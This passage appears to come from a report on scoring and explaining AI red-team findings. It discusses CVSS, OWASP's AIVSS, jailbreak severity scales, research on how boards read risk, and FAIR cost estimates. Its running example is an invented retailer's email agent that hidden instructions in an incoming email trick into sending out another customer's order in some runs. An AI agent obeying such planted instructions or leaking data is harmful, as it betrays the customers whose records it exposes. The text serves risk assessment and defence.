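`CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:L/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`

and the base score is 6.9, the top of the Medium band. A scorer who thinks the loss is High, because the attacker can come back for more orders, changes `VC:L` to `VC:H` and gets 8.7.

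None of the eleven questions is about how often the attack works. The closest is Attack Requirements (`AT`), which has only two answers, None and Present. Under the CVSS specification, one reason to choose Present is that the attack may have to be launched several times. Choosing Present would lower the retailer's score from 6.9 to 6.3. But the answer is the same for an attack that works one time in seven and one that works one time in a thousand. This seldom matters for ordinary software, because an exploit that works once will usually work again.

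CVSS measures damage to computer systems, which makes it a poor fit for many jailbreaks. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, no system loses data or stops working, so all six impact metrics are rated None and the score is 0.

### Adding the agent's abilities to the score

OWASP built the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) on the idea that an agent's abilities multiply the harm a flaw can do. OWASP's example is a flaw that lets an attacker query a database. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent with the same flaw could read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor.

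AIVSS starts from the CVSS 4.0 base score, $B$, and adds an uplift that fills part of the gap between $B$ and 10. It then multiplies the total by a factor for existing protections. In version 0.8, which was current in July 2026 according to Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, the formula is

$$\text{uplift} = (10-B)\times\frac{F}{10}\times T, \qquad \text{AIVSS} = (B+\text{uplift})\times M$$

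$T$, the threat multiplier, is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown a working attack, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The red team's email is a working attack, so $T$ is 0.97. $F$ is the sum of ten factors, each of which the scorer sets to 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | Score | Possible reason in the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | The agent sends email without approval |
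| Tools | 1 | It can open any order and write to anyone |
| Language | 1 | Ordinary text decides which tools it uses |
| Context | 1 | It acts on emails, order data and policy documents |
| Non-determinism | 1 | The same email leaks an order in some runs only |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show what it did but not why |
| Persistence | 0.5 | It remembers one conversation at a time |
| Changing identity | 0 | It always uses the same account |
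| Work with other agents | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | It cannot change its own instructions or tools |

These add up to 6, so the uplift is $3.1\times0.6\times0.97=1.80$, and the score before any reduction for protections is 8.7.

The mitigation factor, $M$, has three possible values.

| Protections | What OWASP means by it | $M$ | Retailer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or weak | Absent or ineffective | 1.00 | 8.7 (High) |
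| Partial | Incomplete, unreliable or not tested realistically | 0.83 | 7.2 (High) |
| Strong | In place, validated and consistently enforceable | 0.67 | 5.8 (Medium) |

One judgement therefore moves the finding from High to Medium. OWASP sensibly tells scorers to assume no mitigation unless they can demonstrate some, but its definition of "strong" does not specify how many tests are needed. After the repair, the retailer's engineers might cite their 50 clean runs as validation, although those runs are compatible with a leak rate of up to 6%.

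Changing one of the ten factors by half a point moves the retailer's unmitigated score by only about 0.15, so reviewers should spend their meeting time on the mitigation factor and the CVSS vector.

### Consequences of the formula

The AIVSS formula has no input for an attack's measured success rate or any other probability, although OWASP writes that an agent's flaw may appear only under certain random conditions and that assessment should therefore shift from exploitability to probability. An attack that works in 7 of 50 runs gets the same score as one that works in 7 of 5,000 if the scorer's answers are the same.

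Randomness affects the score only through the non-determinism factor, which raises it. Suppose a second retailer's agent is identical except that it leaks an order every time it receives the email. It gets a 0 for non-determinism, so its factor sum is 5 and its score is 8.4, while the agent that leaks in 14% of runs scores 8.7. There is a reason to count non-determinism, since unpredictable behaviour makes an agent harder to test and guard. But here the agent that leaks every time gets the lower score, even though few customers would prefer it.

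Strong mitigation also caps every finding at 6.7, because even a 10 becomes $10\times0.67$. With partial mitigation, the highest possible score is 8.3, so no partly protected flaw can be Critical. OWASP chose 0.67 to reflect its view that no protection can remove all the risk that an agent's abilities add. It calls the value provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report data. However, the formula reduces the whole score, not just the agent's share. OWASP describes the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor", yet with strong mitigation the retailer's leak scores 5.8, below its CVSS score of 6.9.

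The formula also squeezes scores together. If $k$ stands for $FT/10$, the unmitigated score is

$$\text{AIVSS} = 10k+(1-k)B$$

For the retailer, $k$ is 0.582, so the score is about $5.8+0.42B$. If other flaws in the same agent have the same factors, a one-point difference in CVSS score becomes a 0.42-point difference in the final score. Unmitigated flaws with CVSS scores from 2.8 to 7.4 are rated High, those with higher scores are rated Critical, and no unmitigated flaw can be rated Low.

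AIVSS scores also cluster near the top of the scale in OWASP's worked scenarios. Of the first eight, CVSS rates three as Critical, three as High and two as Medium. AIVSS rates seven as Critical and gives the eighth 8.9. A security team with eight such findings would learn little from the AIVSS ratings about which to repair first.

In one of those scenarios, an attacker tricks an agent into shutting down a city's water supply. Its CVSS base score is 6.9, the same as for the retailer's leaked order. The water attack requires access to the local network and high privileges, which lowers its score, while anyone can attempt the email attack. Their AIVSS scores differ by half a point, 9.2 against 8.7. These scores are a poor guide to how much harm an attack would do.

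### What the decimals are worth

OWASP warns against averaging its scores, because the step from 5 to 6 is not the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. If the retailer has one finding at 9.5 and three at 4.0, the average of 5.4 hides the most severe one. OWASP also advises teams to ignore differences within a band, so 9.4 and 9.7 count as equally urgent.

Both warnings are right, but the formula adds, subtracts and multiplies numbers whose steps have no fixed size, and OWASP still treats a difference across a band boundary, such as 6.8 against 7.2, as meaningful. With partial mitigation, the retailer's leak scores 7.2. A scorer who lowers tools, context and non-determinism by half a point each gets 6.9, which moves the finding from High to Medium even though no one has learned anything new about the agent. So when a score is near a boundary, a team should treat the band as undecided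 and look at the answers that produced the score.

Westcott, who works for the security company Spektion, objects on practical grounds that scorers need to understand the whole system and have expertise in both AI and security. They also have to reassess a finding whenever the system changes in a way that could affect its risk. OpenAI's coding tool Codex had 555 stable releases between January and mid-July 2026. If 3% of them required a reassessment, a company would have rescored a single flaw at least 15 times. Westcott instead recommends monitoring what programs do while they run, and Spektion sells software that does this, but the release count is a fair measure of the workload.

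Westcott also writes that AIVSS needs a published CVE. OWASP's method needs only a CVSS 4.0 score, and the retailer can work out its own vector for an unpublished flaw.

### Scoring what a jailbreak gives an attacker

AI companies have been developing separate scales for jailbreaks. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style rating system. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy.

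Those dimensions resemble the ones in a draft that Anthropic published soon after it announced the return of its model Claude Fable 5 on 30 June. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that export controls had led to a brief suspension of the model. The draft covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (Informational) to CJS-4 (Critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes and adds the ratings.

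| Axis | What raises the score | What gives a zero |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts | The attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | The model does most of the work | *(the draft describes this axis only by its high end)* |
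| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could would be serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw. Since the score can change over time, it needs a date, as a success rate does.

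Anthropic accounts for unreliability more usefully than AIVSS does. If a jailbreak produces many answers and only an expert can pick out the ones that work, its capability gain falls, because the attacker still needs that expertise. By this reasoning, a low success rate matters less when failures are easy to recognise. Someone who emails the retailer's agent can see at once whether an order has come back, so six failures for every success waste little more than the attacker's time. With complex attack code, an attacker may spend days discovering that it does not work.

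The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak produced one extremely dangerous result, even by a narrow or unreliable technique, or if no repair is likely soon. This rule stops a vendor from getting a finished score lowered, but the vendor can still choose low scores on the four axes. Because discoverability is one of those axes, publishing a technique raises its severity, and a vendor can lower it by persuading the researcher to keep quiet. The score is therefore a reasonable measure of current danger but a poor basis for deciding what the researcher's work was worth.

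Anthropic did not design its scale for findings like the retailer's leak. If it were applied anyway, the capability gain would probably be zero, because the email gets the attacker another customer's order but no hacking expertise, and the leak would be rated CJS-0. The same leak scores 8.7 on AIVSS. Anthropic's scale measures what an attacker learns from the model, while AIVSS measures what the agent does to the company that runs it. A report that rates a finding "High" or "Informational" should therefore name the scale it used.

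0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for AI flaws, gives breadth much more weight:

$$\text{score}=10\,(0.25\,V+0.15\,M+0.3\,R+0.3\,D)$$

$V$ is the share of tested vendors that the jailbreak affects, and $M$ (unrelated to the mitigation factor above) is the share of tested models. $R$ is the share of subject areas to which it transfers, and $D$ is the average fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with a fidelity of 80%, scores 6.95. A perfect attack on one vendor's only tested model can get a low score even if millions of people use that model. The shares also depend on which vendors and models the tester chose, so two testers can give the same technique different scores.

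### How far scorers agree

The US government's vulnerability database and Microsoft gave EchoLeak different CVSS scores, and research on CVSS suggests that such differences are common. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) points out that CVSS is supposed to give the same result whoever does the scoring. To test this, the study asked 196 people who use CVSS professionally to rate common types of flaw.

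Participants disagreed on where the attacker has to be, on whether another person has to act for the attack to work, and on Scope, which in the older CVSS version 3.1 recorded whether the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component. The disagreements involved familiar flaws, including out-of-bounds write and cross-site scripting, the top two on MITRE's 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. Participants also gave inconsistent ratings to minor security deficiencies, such as a server that reveals its software version, and some doubted that CVSS was suitable for these.

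In a follow-up survey of 59 of the users, 68% gave the same flaws a different severity rating than they had before. So besides getting a second opinion, the retailer's team could have the original scorer rate the leak again a month later, without seeing the first vector.

CVSS 4.0 has since replaced Scope with separate impact ratings for the vulnerable system and for other systems. OWASP considers the ratings for other systems especially important for agents, since a hijacked agent can reach whatever its tools can reach. But scorers still have to decide where the vulnerable system ends. They could treat the retailer's order database as part of the agent's system or as a separate system that the agent damages.

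Scorers could dispute OWASP's own examples in the same way. In its first scenario, an attacker types malicious instructions into an agent's interface and the agent acts on them. OWASP's vector includes `UI:A`, which means a person other than the attacker must actively take part, but the scenario mentions no such person. With `UI:N`, the base score would be 10.0 instead of 9.4.

AIVSS adds twelve judgements to the eleven in CVSS. Three careful people could score the retailer's leak like this:

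| Scorer | CVSS base | Factor sum | Mitigation | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts one leaked order as a Low loss and gives the existing filters no credit | 6.9 | 6 | None | 8.7 (High) |
| Counts the loss as High, because the attacker can repeat it | 8.7 | 6 | None | 9.5 (Critical) |
| Marks special conditions as Present, gives tools and context 0.5 each, and counts the filters as partial protection | 6.3 | 5 | Partial | 6.7 (Medium) |

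All three scorers have read the same log and accept the same 7 leaks in 50 runs, and each choice is defensible under the published rules. The example is invented, so it does not show how often real scorers would differ this much.

A scorer's interests can push a severity score up or down. A company that sells repairs benefits from a Critical rating, while the engineer who built the filter may consider it strong protection. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to make repairs.

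CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, proposes that the government assess severity. CAISI and the National Security Agency would take in newly reported jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try them on other developers' models before assessing severity. This would take the decision away from both the finder and the vendor. The process would suit a jailbreak that threatens national security much better than a leak of one shop's orders.

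### Scores or decision trees

Most users in the CVSS survey knew about its problems and still found it useful, with good reason. A company with thousands of known flaws has to decide which to fix first, and a rough order is better than dealing with whichever report arrived last. The vector also makes it easy to see where scorers disagree, which a bare "High" from each of two experts would hide. If two people publish 6.9 and 8.7, anyone can compare the strings, see that they differ only on `VC`, and argue about whether one order at a time is a Low or a High loss.

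Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw in the near future, which a vector does not do. The red team's 14% is instead the chance that an attack works once somebody tries it. EPSS does not cover the retailer's leak because the leak has no CVE number.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) as an alternative to numerical scores. The user answers a short series of questions arranged as a decision tree, and each path ends in an action, such as repairing the flaw immediately or at the next scheduled update. Companies that make software have a different tree from companies that use it, because the two have different decisions to make.

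A tree for the retailer might look like this:

| Question | Answer before the repair | If the answer were different |
|---|---|---|
| Did real customer data reach someone who had no right to it? | Yes | Look for an invented order or a faulty judge |
| Can an outsider do this without an account? | Yes | Repair at the next scheduled update |
| Would 20 emails probably be enough to get an order? | Yes, 95% at the measured rate | Repair at the next scheduled update |
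| Does a check outside the model block it? | No | Keep testing, and repair at the next scheduled update |
| **Action** | **Stop the agent from sending order details until a permission check is in place** | |

The third question takes into account the success rate, which AIVSS leaves out, and it can be answered from a small sample. The red team's 50 runs are compatible with leak rates from 7% to 26%. Even at 7%, twenty independent emails would get at least one order 77% of the time, so the answer is yes across the whole interval.

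A decision tree still depends on judgement, because somebody has to choose the questions and the cutoffs. At a leak rate of 4%, at least one of twenty emails would succeed 56% of the time and the retailer would act at once, but at 3% that figure falls to 46% and the repair could wait. People can also disagree about an answer, but each disagreement concerns one plain question, and the team can see whether it would change the action.

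OWASP is working on an SSVC method for agents to complement AIVSS. Its decision tree would turn an AIVSS severity band into a decision. Westcott says OWASP already offers a calculator that combines SSVC and AIVSS. If the tree takes only the band from AIVSS, it will still need a separate question about how often the attack works.

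## Surveys and experiments: how non-technical decision-makers read risk

Engineers can use a severity score or a decision tree to agree on which repair comes first, but somebody still has to approve the spending. At the retailer, that may be a finance director who has never seen a CVSS vector. Research on how such people handle security reports consists mostly of interviews about conventional cybersecurity.

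### What boards do with a security report

For *Cyber security is a dark art* (2022), Da Silva and Jensen interviewed 15 chief information security officers (CISOs), who run a company's security, and six other senior leaders. Most of the 18 companies were UK-based multinationals. The CISOs worked largely as interpreters. One described leaving out the type of ransomware and instead explaining how exposed the company was, what an attack might cost and what it would cost to reduce the risk. Another admitted it would be "very easy to mislead" the board, because its members did not know enough to notice. The interviewer was also a practising CISO, which the study lists as a possible source of bias.

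In Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse's *Where Are We On Cyber?* (2025), 18 executives, outside directors, CISOs and consultants from very large UK companies described what boards do with this information. Usually the board's only real decision was the size of the security budget. Some directors avoided basic questions for fear of revealing how little they knew. One CISO had lost count of how often a board had asked whether the budget and the pace were right, and another had told the board that greater challenge from its members would help more than extra money. If the retailer's finance director asks no questions, the red team shouldn't assume that the director has understood.

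Directors who lack security expertise may not notice that this affects the questions they ask. *Inexpert Supervision*, a study based on interviews with 20 US directors and 18 security executives and consultants, asked whether expertise affects the questions that directors put to a CISO. Eight of 13 directors without security expertise thought it made no substantial difference. All five expert directors thought it did, as did 12 of 13 executives and consultants. In one company, the CISO had given the board a list of questions to ask the CISO.

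In the same study, another 33 CISOs estimated what share of CISOs filter their reports to make themselves or their bosses look better. The median estimate was 40%. These are guesses about colleagues, and security experts have a professional interest in saying that boards need expertise. Still, a budget holder who can't judge a report's content depends heavily on its author's honesty.

Technical knowledge doesn't guarantee a good decision either. *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (2021) analysed a game in which teams choose a company's security investments, and found that security specialists did no better than managers or board-level executives. Opdenbusch and colleagues report that the sample was 208 sessions, 44 of them with board members. A finance director may therefore choose as well as an engineer once somebody has set out the options. In a real company, though, the chief information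 security officer often decides which options the board sees.

Claims from industry surveys are bigger but rest on less evidence. According to IT Brew's *CISOs are meeting with board leaders but are they being heard* (2026), 53% of boards in a survey by the research company IANS and two partners wanted better reporting on evolving threats. SecurityBrief US's *CISOs brief boards often but lack strategic influence* (2026) reports that the survey included 17 directors, so the 53% represents nine people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 74%.

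Gartner, which sells advice to executives, surveyed 330 outside directors in 2025, and 10% expressed strong confidence in the value of cybersecurity spending. IT-Online reported this as 90% lacking confidence, but that 90% would include anyone moderately confident.

### Amber lights and coloured grids

Boards often receive risks rated red, amber or green, like traffic lights. All 11 CISOs whom Barre, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Fifty Shades of Orange* used these ratings, and one had seen a board repeatedly postpone its amber risks. In Computer Weekly's *Dutch study uncovers cognitive biases undermining cyber security board decisions*, Barre calls amber a "parking space" and describes a tendency to move red risks towards amber to gain more time for discussion.

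These accounts of boards come only from CISOs. The researchers also described each bias and asked the CISOs whether they recognised it, which makes them more likely to say yes. Ten of the 11 recognised boards' avoidance of ambiguous risks, so the pattern is familiar to them, but the interviews can't show how often it occurs. Barre and colleagues plan an experiment on amber ratings.

The retailer's leak could easily end up amber, since careful scorers could rate it anywhere from Medium to Critical. If the report uses a colour, it should also state an action and a date, such as "Amber: add the permission check by 30 June". Any delay by the board would then mean postponing a specific repair.

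Many reports place each risk on a grid of likelihood against impact. Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that they can rank risks in the wrong order.

Suppose the retailer's grid has three levels of yearly likelihood (under 20%, 20% to 60%, and over 60%) and three levels of impact (under 100 exposed orders, 100 to 1,000, and over 1,000). A risk is amber if it is medium on both scales, and red if it is high on one and at least medium on the other.

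| Invented risk | Chance in a year | Orders exposed if it happens | Colour | Average orders exposed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in email | 65% (high) | 110 (medium) | Red | 72 |
| Stolen employee password | 55% (medium) | 900 (medium) | Amber | 495 |

The grid ranks the email attack first, although the stolen password would expose nearly seven times as many orders on average. This happens because 110 and 900 orders fall in the same impact band, while a small difference in likelihood puts the email attack in a higher likelihood band. A retailer that especially fears large breaches would have even more reason to deal with the password first.

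Talbot, a risk consultant, quotes Cox's summary that typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. A grid's ranking can be worse than random when likelier risks tend to be less harmful, as in the table.

Cox's argument is mathematical. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments on flood risks, run with 2,699 members of the UK public to find out how people read grids. In the first, people who saw a standard grid answered an average of 7.6 of 18 comparison questions correctly, against 7.2 for people who read a short text, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

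Changing the labels helped much more. Each level on the grid stood for a value five times as large as the one below, but grids usually number such levels 1 to 5. When the researchers labelled them 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead, the average score in the second experiment rose from 7.6 to 10.4. Some of the questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which readers could work out directly from the new labels, but the improvement remained when the researchers left those questions out.

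Even with the better labels, people got more than 40% of the comparison questions wrong. Managers who use grids regularly might do better. For a report with only a few findings, the retailer could skip the grid and list the estimated numbers, as the last column of the table does.

### Words, percentages and counts

Readers can also misinterpret risk when a report uses words instead of numbers. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports containing phrases such as "very likely", and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. With words alone, people's ranges overlapped with the official ranges for those phrases by an average of 32%. When the sentence gave the official range in brackets after the phrase, the overlap rose to 66%. Putting the numbers in a linked table or a pop-up didn't help nearly as much.

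Wintle and colleagues built on an experiment by Budescu and colleagues, who used sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In the earlier experiment, readers' interpretations matched the IPCC's intended meaning 40% of the time with numbers in brackets and 27% with a link to a table, which people opened only about one time in eight. The two experiments measured agreement differently, so their percentages aren't comparable, but both suggest that a glossary at the back of a red-team report will do little to help readers.

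Official definitions of "likely" also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists it as 66% to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66% to 100% at the IPCC and 60% to 90% at NATO.

AI findings add a further ambiguity, because two accurate reports could use opposite words for the same agent, depending on the number of tries. On the IPCC's scale, one copy of the red team's email is "unlikely" to extract an order from the retailer's agent (14%), but at least one of twenty copies is "very likely" to succeed (95%).

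A bare percentage can mislead too. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of medical decision aids, warns against phrases like "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because they don't specify the group the percentage refers to. The retailer's finance director could take "a 14% chance of a data leak" to mean 14% of customers, 14% of ordinary emails or a one-in-seven chance this year. "In our test, 7 of 50 attack emails made the agent send out another customer's order" is harder to misread.

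Counts are especially useful when a reader has to combine several rates. Suppose 2% of the retailer's outgoing emails contain a leak, and a vendor offers a filter that catches 80% of leaks but wrongly flags 5% of harmless emails. Out of 1,000 emails, 20 contain a leak, and the filter catches 16 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 16 of the 65 flagged emails, about a quarter, are real leaks, though many people would guess from the percentages that most are.

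Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet, 2015) tested them on 181 executives and 259 management students. Each person had seven minutes to solve two business problems of this kind, such as working out which supplier a defective part probably came from. They solved 19.7% of the problems given in percentages and 38.8% of those given in natural frequencies.

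Most people get Bayesian reasoning problems wrong even when the numbers are given as counts (natural frequencies) instead of percentages. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a review of many experiments in which the success rate was 4% with percentages and 24% with counts. In the paper's own study, many people who received counts converted them back into percentages and got stuck. *The Effects of Working Memory and Probability Format on Bayesian Reasoning* found no significant benefit from counts when people had to do a demanding memory task at the same time. A budget holder with a full agenda may be in a similar position, so the report should do the calculation and state the result: "About one alert in four would be a real leak."

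Pictures can help readers understand simple proportions. An icon array shows one symbol per case and colours in the affected ones. According to the medical review *Beyond Fracture Probability*, such arrays make readers less likely to ignore the size of the group when they see how many people are affected, and help even people who are poor with numbers.

The retailer could print fifty small envelopes, one for each run, with the seven leaks in red, so that readers also see the 43 runs without a leak. It should scatter the red ones among the rest, because the leaks came at random. *Animated Randomness, Avatars, Movement, and Personalization in Risk Graphics* tested ten graphics on 3,630 adults who had calculated their own risk of heart disease. When an animation dispersed the affected icons at random, people's sense of their risk was closer to the calculated figure. The envelopes show only the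 test results, so the retailer still has to explain in the text that the true leak rate could be anywhere from 7% to 26%.

### Four likely misreadings of an AI finding

None of these studies gave a budget holder an AI red-team report and measured what that person understood or decided. The interviews are about conventional security, and the experiments on wording and pictures used floods, intelligence reports, business puzzles and illness. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) advises on how to explain AI safety evidence to senior officials without technical training, but does not test that advice. What follows is therefore inference from related fields.

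Decision-makers are likely to mistake a vivid example for a typical one. A CISO told Barre and colleagues that after the Log4j flaw became public, the board was ready to stop all new technology projects. Directors who have just read a customer's address in a leaked email may similarly conclude that the agent leaks constantly, even though the red team saw it leak only under attack and only in some runs.

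The opposite mistake is to dismiss a finding because it doesn't recur. If the presenter sends the email once, the agent will probably leak nothing, and a finance director used to ordinary software may think the red team made a mistake or that the problem has gone away. Another CISO in the same study complained that boards dislike grey areas and want a yes or a no, but the accurate answer here is that the agent sometimes leaks.

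Decision-makers may read a clean result after the repair as proof of safety. One board in the study concluded that the company was "solid" after it passed an audit. The retailer's 50 clean runs are weaker evidence than an audit, because they tested only one email, while an audit examines a range of controls.

The phrase "the model was tricked" can lead readers to a fourth mistake, which is to think that engineers can block the trick with a patch. A consultant told Opdenbusch and colleagues that boards want to buy a fix and then be "good to go" for several years. That hope is partly reasonable in the retailer's case, because a permission check can close this route to other customers' orders. But an attacker could ask for a refund in the next email instead.

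The right-hand column lists suggested wording for the report that might prevent these mistakes, though nobody has tested it on readers.

| Phrase that invites the mistake | Possible replacement |
|---|---|
| "The agent leaks customer data" (next to a screenshot) | "This is one of 7 leaks in 50 attack emails. The other 43 emails caused no leak." |
| "The attack is reproducible" | "The attack works about one time in seven, so a single try will probably show nothing." |
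| "The agent passed the retest" | "The old email caused no leaks in 50 tries. A leak that happens once in 100 tries would probably escape this test." |
| "The model was tricked, and we have patched it" | "The agent can no longer open other customers' orders. It may still obey hidden instructions in other ways." |

Positive and negative wording can also affect a decision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends negative wording, such as a 10% chance that something will happen instead of a 90% chance that it won't, because positive wording may encourage risk-taking. This advice is sensible for a cautious regulator, but it also benefits a company that sells repairs. Giving both counts, as in the first row of the table, avoids having to choose between the two wordings.

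### When the summary figure hides the test

Executives often receive only a summary, and they may misread its headline figure. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* documents a commercial vulnerability scanner's reports, in which the overall attack success rate covers only attacks that received a valid response. If a scan sends 100 attacks, 40 end in errors and 12 of the other 60 succeed, the reported rate is 20%, but an executive could easily think that 20 of the 100 attacks worked.

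Leaving errors out of the rate is defensible, as Erdem's server faults showed. But 40 errors in a scan leave much of the planned test incomplete, so evaluators should report the number of errors alongside the rate.

The scanner also runs each attack several times but counts it only once, however many runs succeed. An attack that worked in one run out of five therefore adds as much to the headline figure as one that worked in all five, although a budget holder would probably want to deal with the more reliable attack first.

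Palo Alto Networks provides a spreadsheet with the details of every run for security staff and a PDF that summarizes the findings for executives. Users can correct the judge's verdicts and recalculate the scores, and both documents then show the original verdict, the correction and who made it. An executive can't be expected to check all this, but whoever presents the PDF could add one line: "Of the 100 attacks we sent, 40 failed for technical reasons, 48 did not work, and 12 worked at least once."

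### Live demonstrations

Boards have little time for security, and the interviews suggest that showing them the leak as it happens would get their attention. A CISO told Da Silva and Jensen how frightened executives became during war games, in which they act out a simulated attack. An executive in Opdenbusch and colleagues' study thought that one board had "benefitted immensely" from such an exercise. Real attacks are even more persuasive. A CISO quoted in Computer Weekly found that after an attack on a competitor, directors stood ready with "a bag of money" and would pay for red-team exercises.

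Attention doesn't always lead to a better decision, as with the board that wanted to stop every technology project after Log4j. A chief executive told Da Silva and Jensen that constant alarm makes people stop taking the subject seriously. One outside director in the study by Opdenbusch and colleagues considered war games a waste of time for boards, because running a crisis is the executives' job.

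Anyone demonstrating an AI failure also has to choose which run to show. A recording of one of the seven leaks makes the attack look certain to work, while a single live attempt will probably make it look harmless, even though both are real runs of the same attack on the same agent.

The retailer's red team could instead send twenty emails to a copy of the agent with invented customers, and show every result. It should announce the number beforehand so that nobody can suspect it of continuing until something leaks. At the measured rate, the audience would see, on average, about three runs with a leak and seventeen without one. If twenty runs take too long for a meeting, the team could play two recordings, one with a leak and one without, and say how many runs ended each way.

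The same demonstration would be much less informative after the repair. Twenty emails without a leak would look convincing beside the earlier result, but they are compatible with a leak rate of up to 13.9%, almost exactly the rate the team first measured. To show that the repair works, the team would do better to call the order search directly, request another customer's order and show the audience that the permission check blocks it.

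Before the meeting, the team could also show the report to a manager who took no part in the test and ask how many of the next 100 such emails would cause a leak, whether the problem is over, and what an attacker could still do. If the manager answers "none", "yes" and "nothing", the team needs to rewrite the report. Researchers could turn the same questions into an experiment by giving different versions of one red-team report to randomly chosen budget holders and asking which repairs they would fund.

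## Cost models: turning a finding into a spending decision

A finance director may understand perfectly well that 7 of 50 attack emails caused a leak and still not know whether a repair is worth its price. The usual starting point is to estimate what the leak would cost in an average year if nobody repaired it:

$$\text{expected annual loss}=\text{attempts per year}\times\text{success rate}\times\text{loss per success}$$

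The red team measured only the success rate. The other inputs below, like all the costs in this section, are invented.

| Case | Attack emails per year | Success rate | Loss per leak | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 7% | £500 | £700 |
| Middle | 100 | 14% | £2,000 | £28,000 |
| High | 500 | 26% | £10,000 | £1,300,000 |
| High divided by low | 25 | 3.7 | 20 | about 1,860 |

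The success rates in the low and high cases are the ends of the 95% interval for 7 leaks in 50 runs. These rates differ by a factor of less than four, while the number of attempts differs by a factor of 25 and the loss per leak by a factor of 20. More test runs would therefore hardly narrow the estimate of expected loss. Even if 500 runs narrowed the interval to 11% to 17%, the expected loss would still range from £1,100 to £850,000.

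The retailer would learn more by searching its incoming mail for hidden instructions. If three months of mail contained none, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about 12 such emails a year, far below the 500 in the high case. That limit applies only if attackers' behavior stays the same, and it may change once they hear that the attack works. A privacy lawyer and the head of customer service could also help narrow the range for the loss per leak.

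The high case is probably an overestimate. It implies 130 leaks a year at £10,000 each, and the retailer would probably switch the agent off long before the 130th. Many costs also don't grow with each leak, since one investigation can cover twenty leaks.

### Ranges instead of single figures

Many companies organise such estimates with Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as the "probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". In this model, threat event frequency is the number of attempts and susceptibility is the success rate. Analysts can break the inputs down further if they have the data.

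The number of attempts depends on how often attackers can act and how likely they are to do so. Anyone can email the retailer, so the likelihood matters more. According to the FAIR Institute, that likelihood depends on what attackers think they would gain, how much effort they expect, and how risky the attack seems.

FAIR divides the loss into primary loss, which comes directly from the event, and secondary loss, which comes from the reactions of customers, regulators and others. Secondary loss doesn't follow every event, so it has its own probability. Suppose each leak costs the retailer £400 in staff time, and one in ten also leads to legal costs and lost customers worth £16,000. The average loss per leak is then $400+0.1\times16{,}000=£2{,}000$, the figure in the middle case.

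FAIR analysts usually enter a range for each input. A computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible losses. This is called a Monte Carlo simulation. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) notes that *ISO/IEC 27005* and similar risk standards don't prescribe one method for estimating loss in money, and builds on FAIR for this reason.

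Suppose each of the retailer's inputs has a 90% chance of lying between its low and high values, varies independently of the others, and follows a log-normal curve, which allows for a few very large values. The expected annual loss then has a median of about £30,000 and a 90% range of about £3,000 to £300,000. The original extremes of £700 and £1.3 million are much less likely, because all three inputs would have to be near their limits at once. Knowing that the success rate was exactly 14% would narrow the range only to about £3,500 to £280,000.

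The mean of this distribution is about £80,000, well above the median, because a few very expensive outcomes pull it up. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) also uses a log-normal curve for the loss per incident, but warns that the curve understates the most extreme losses.

### Which emails count as attempts

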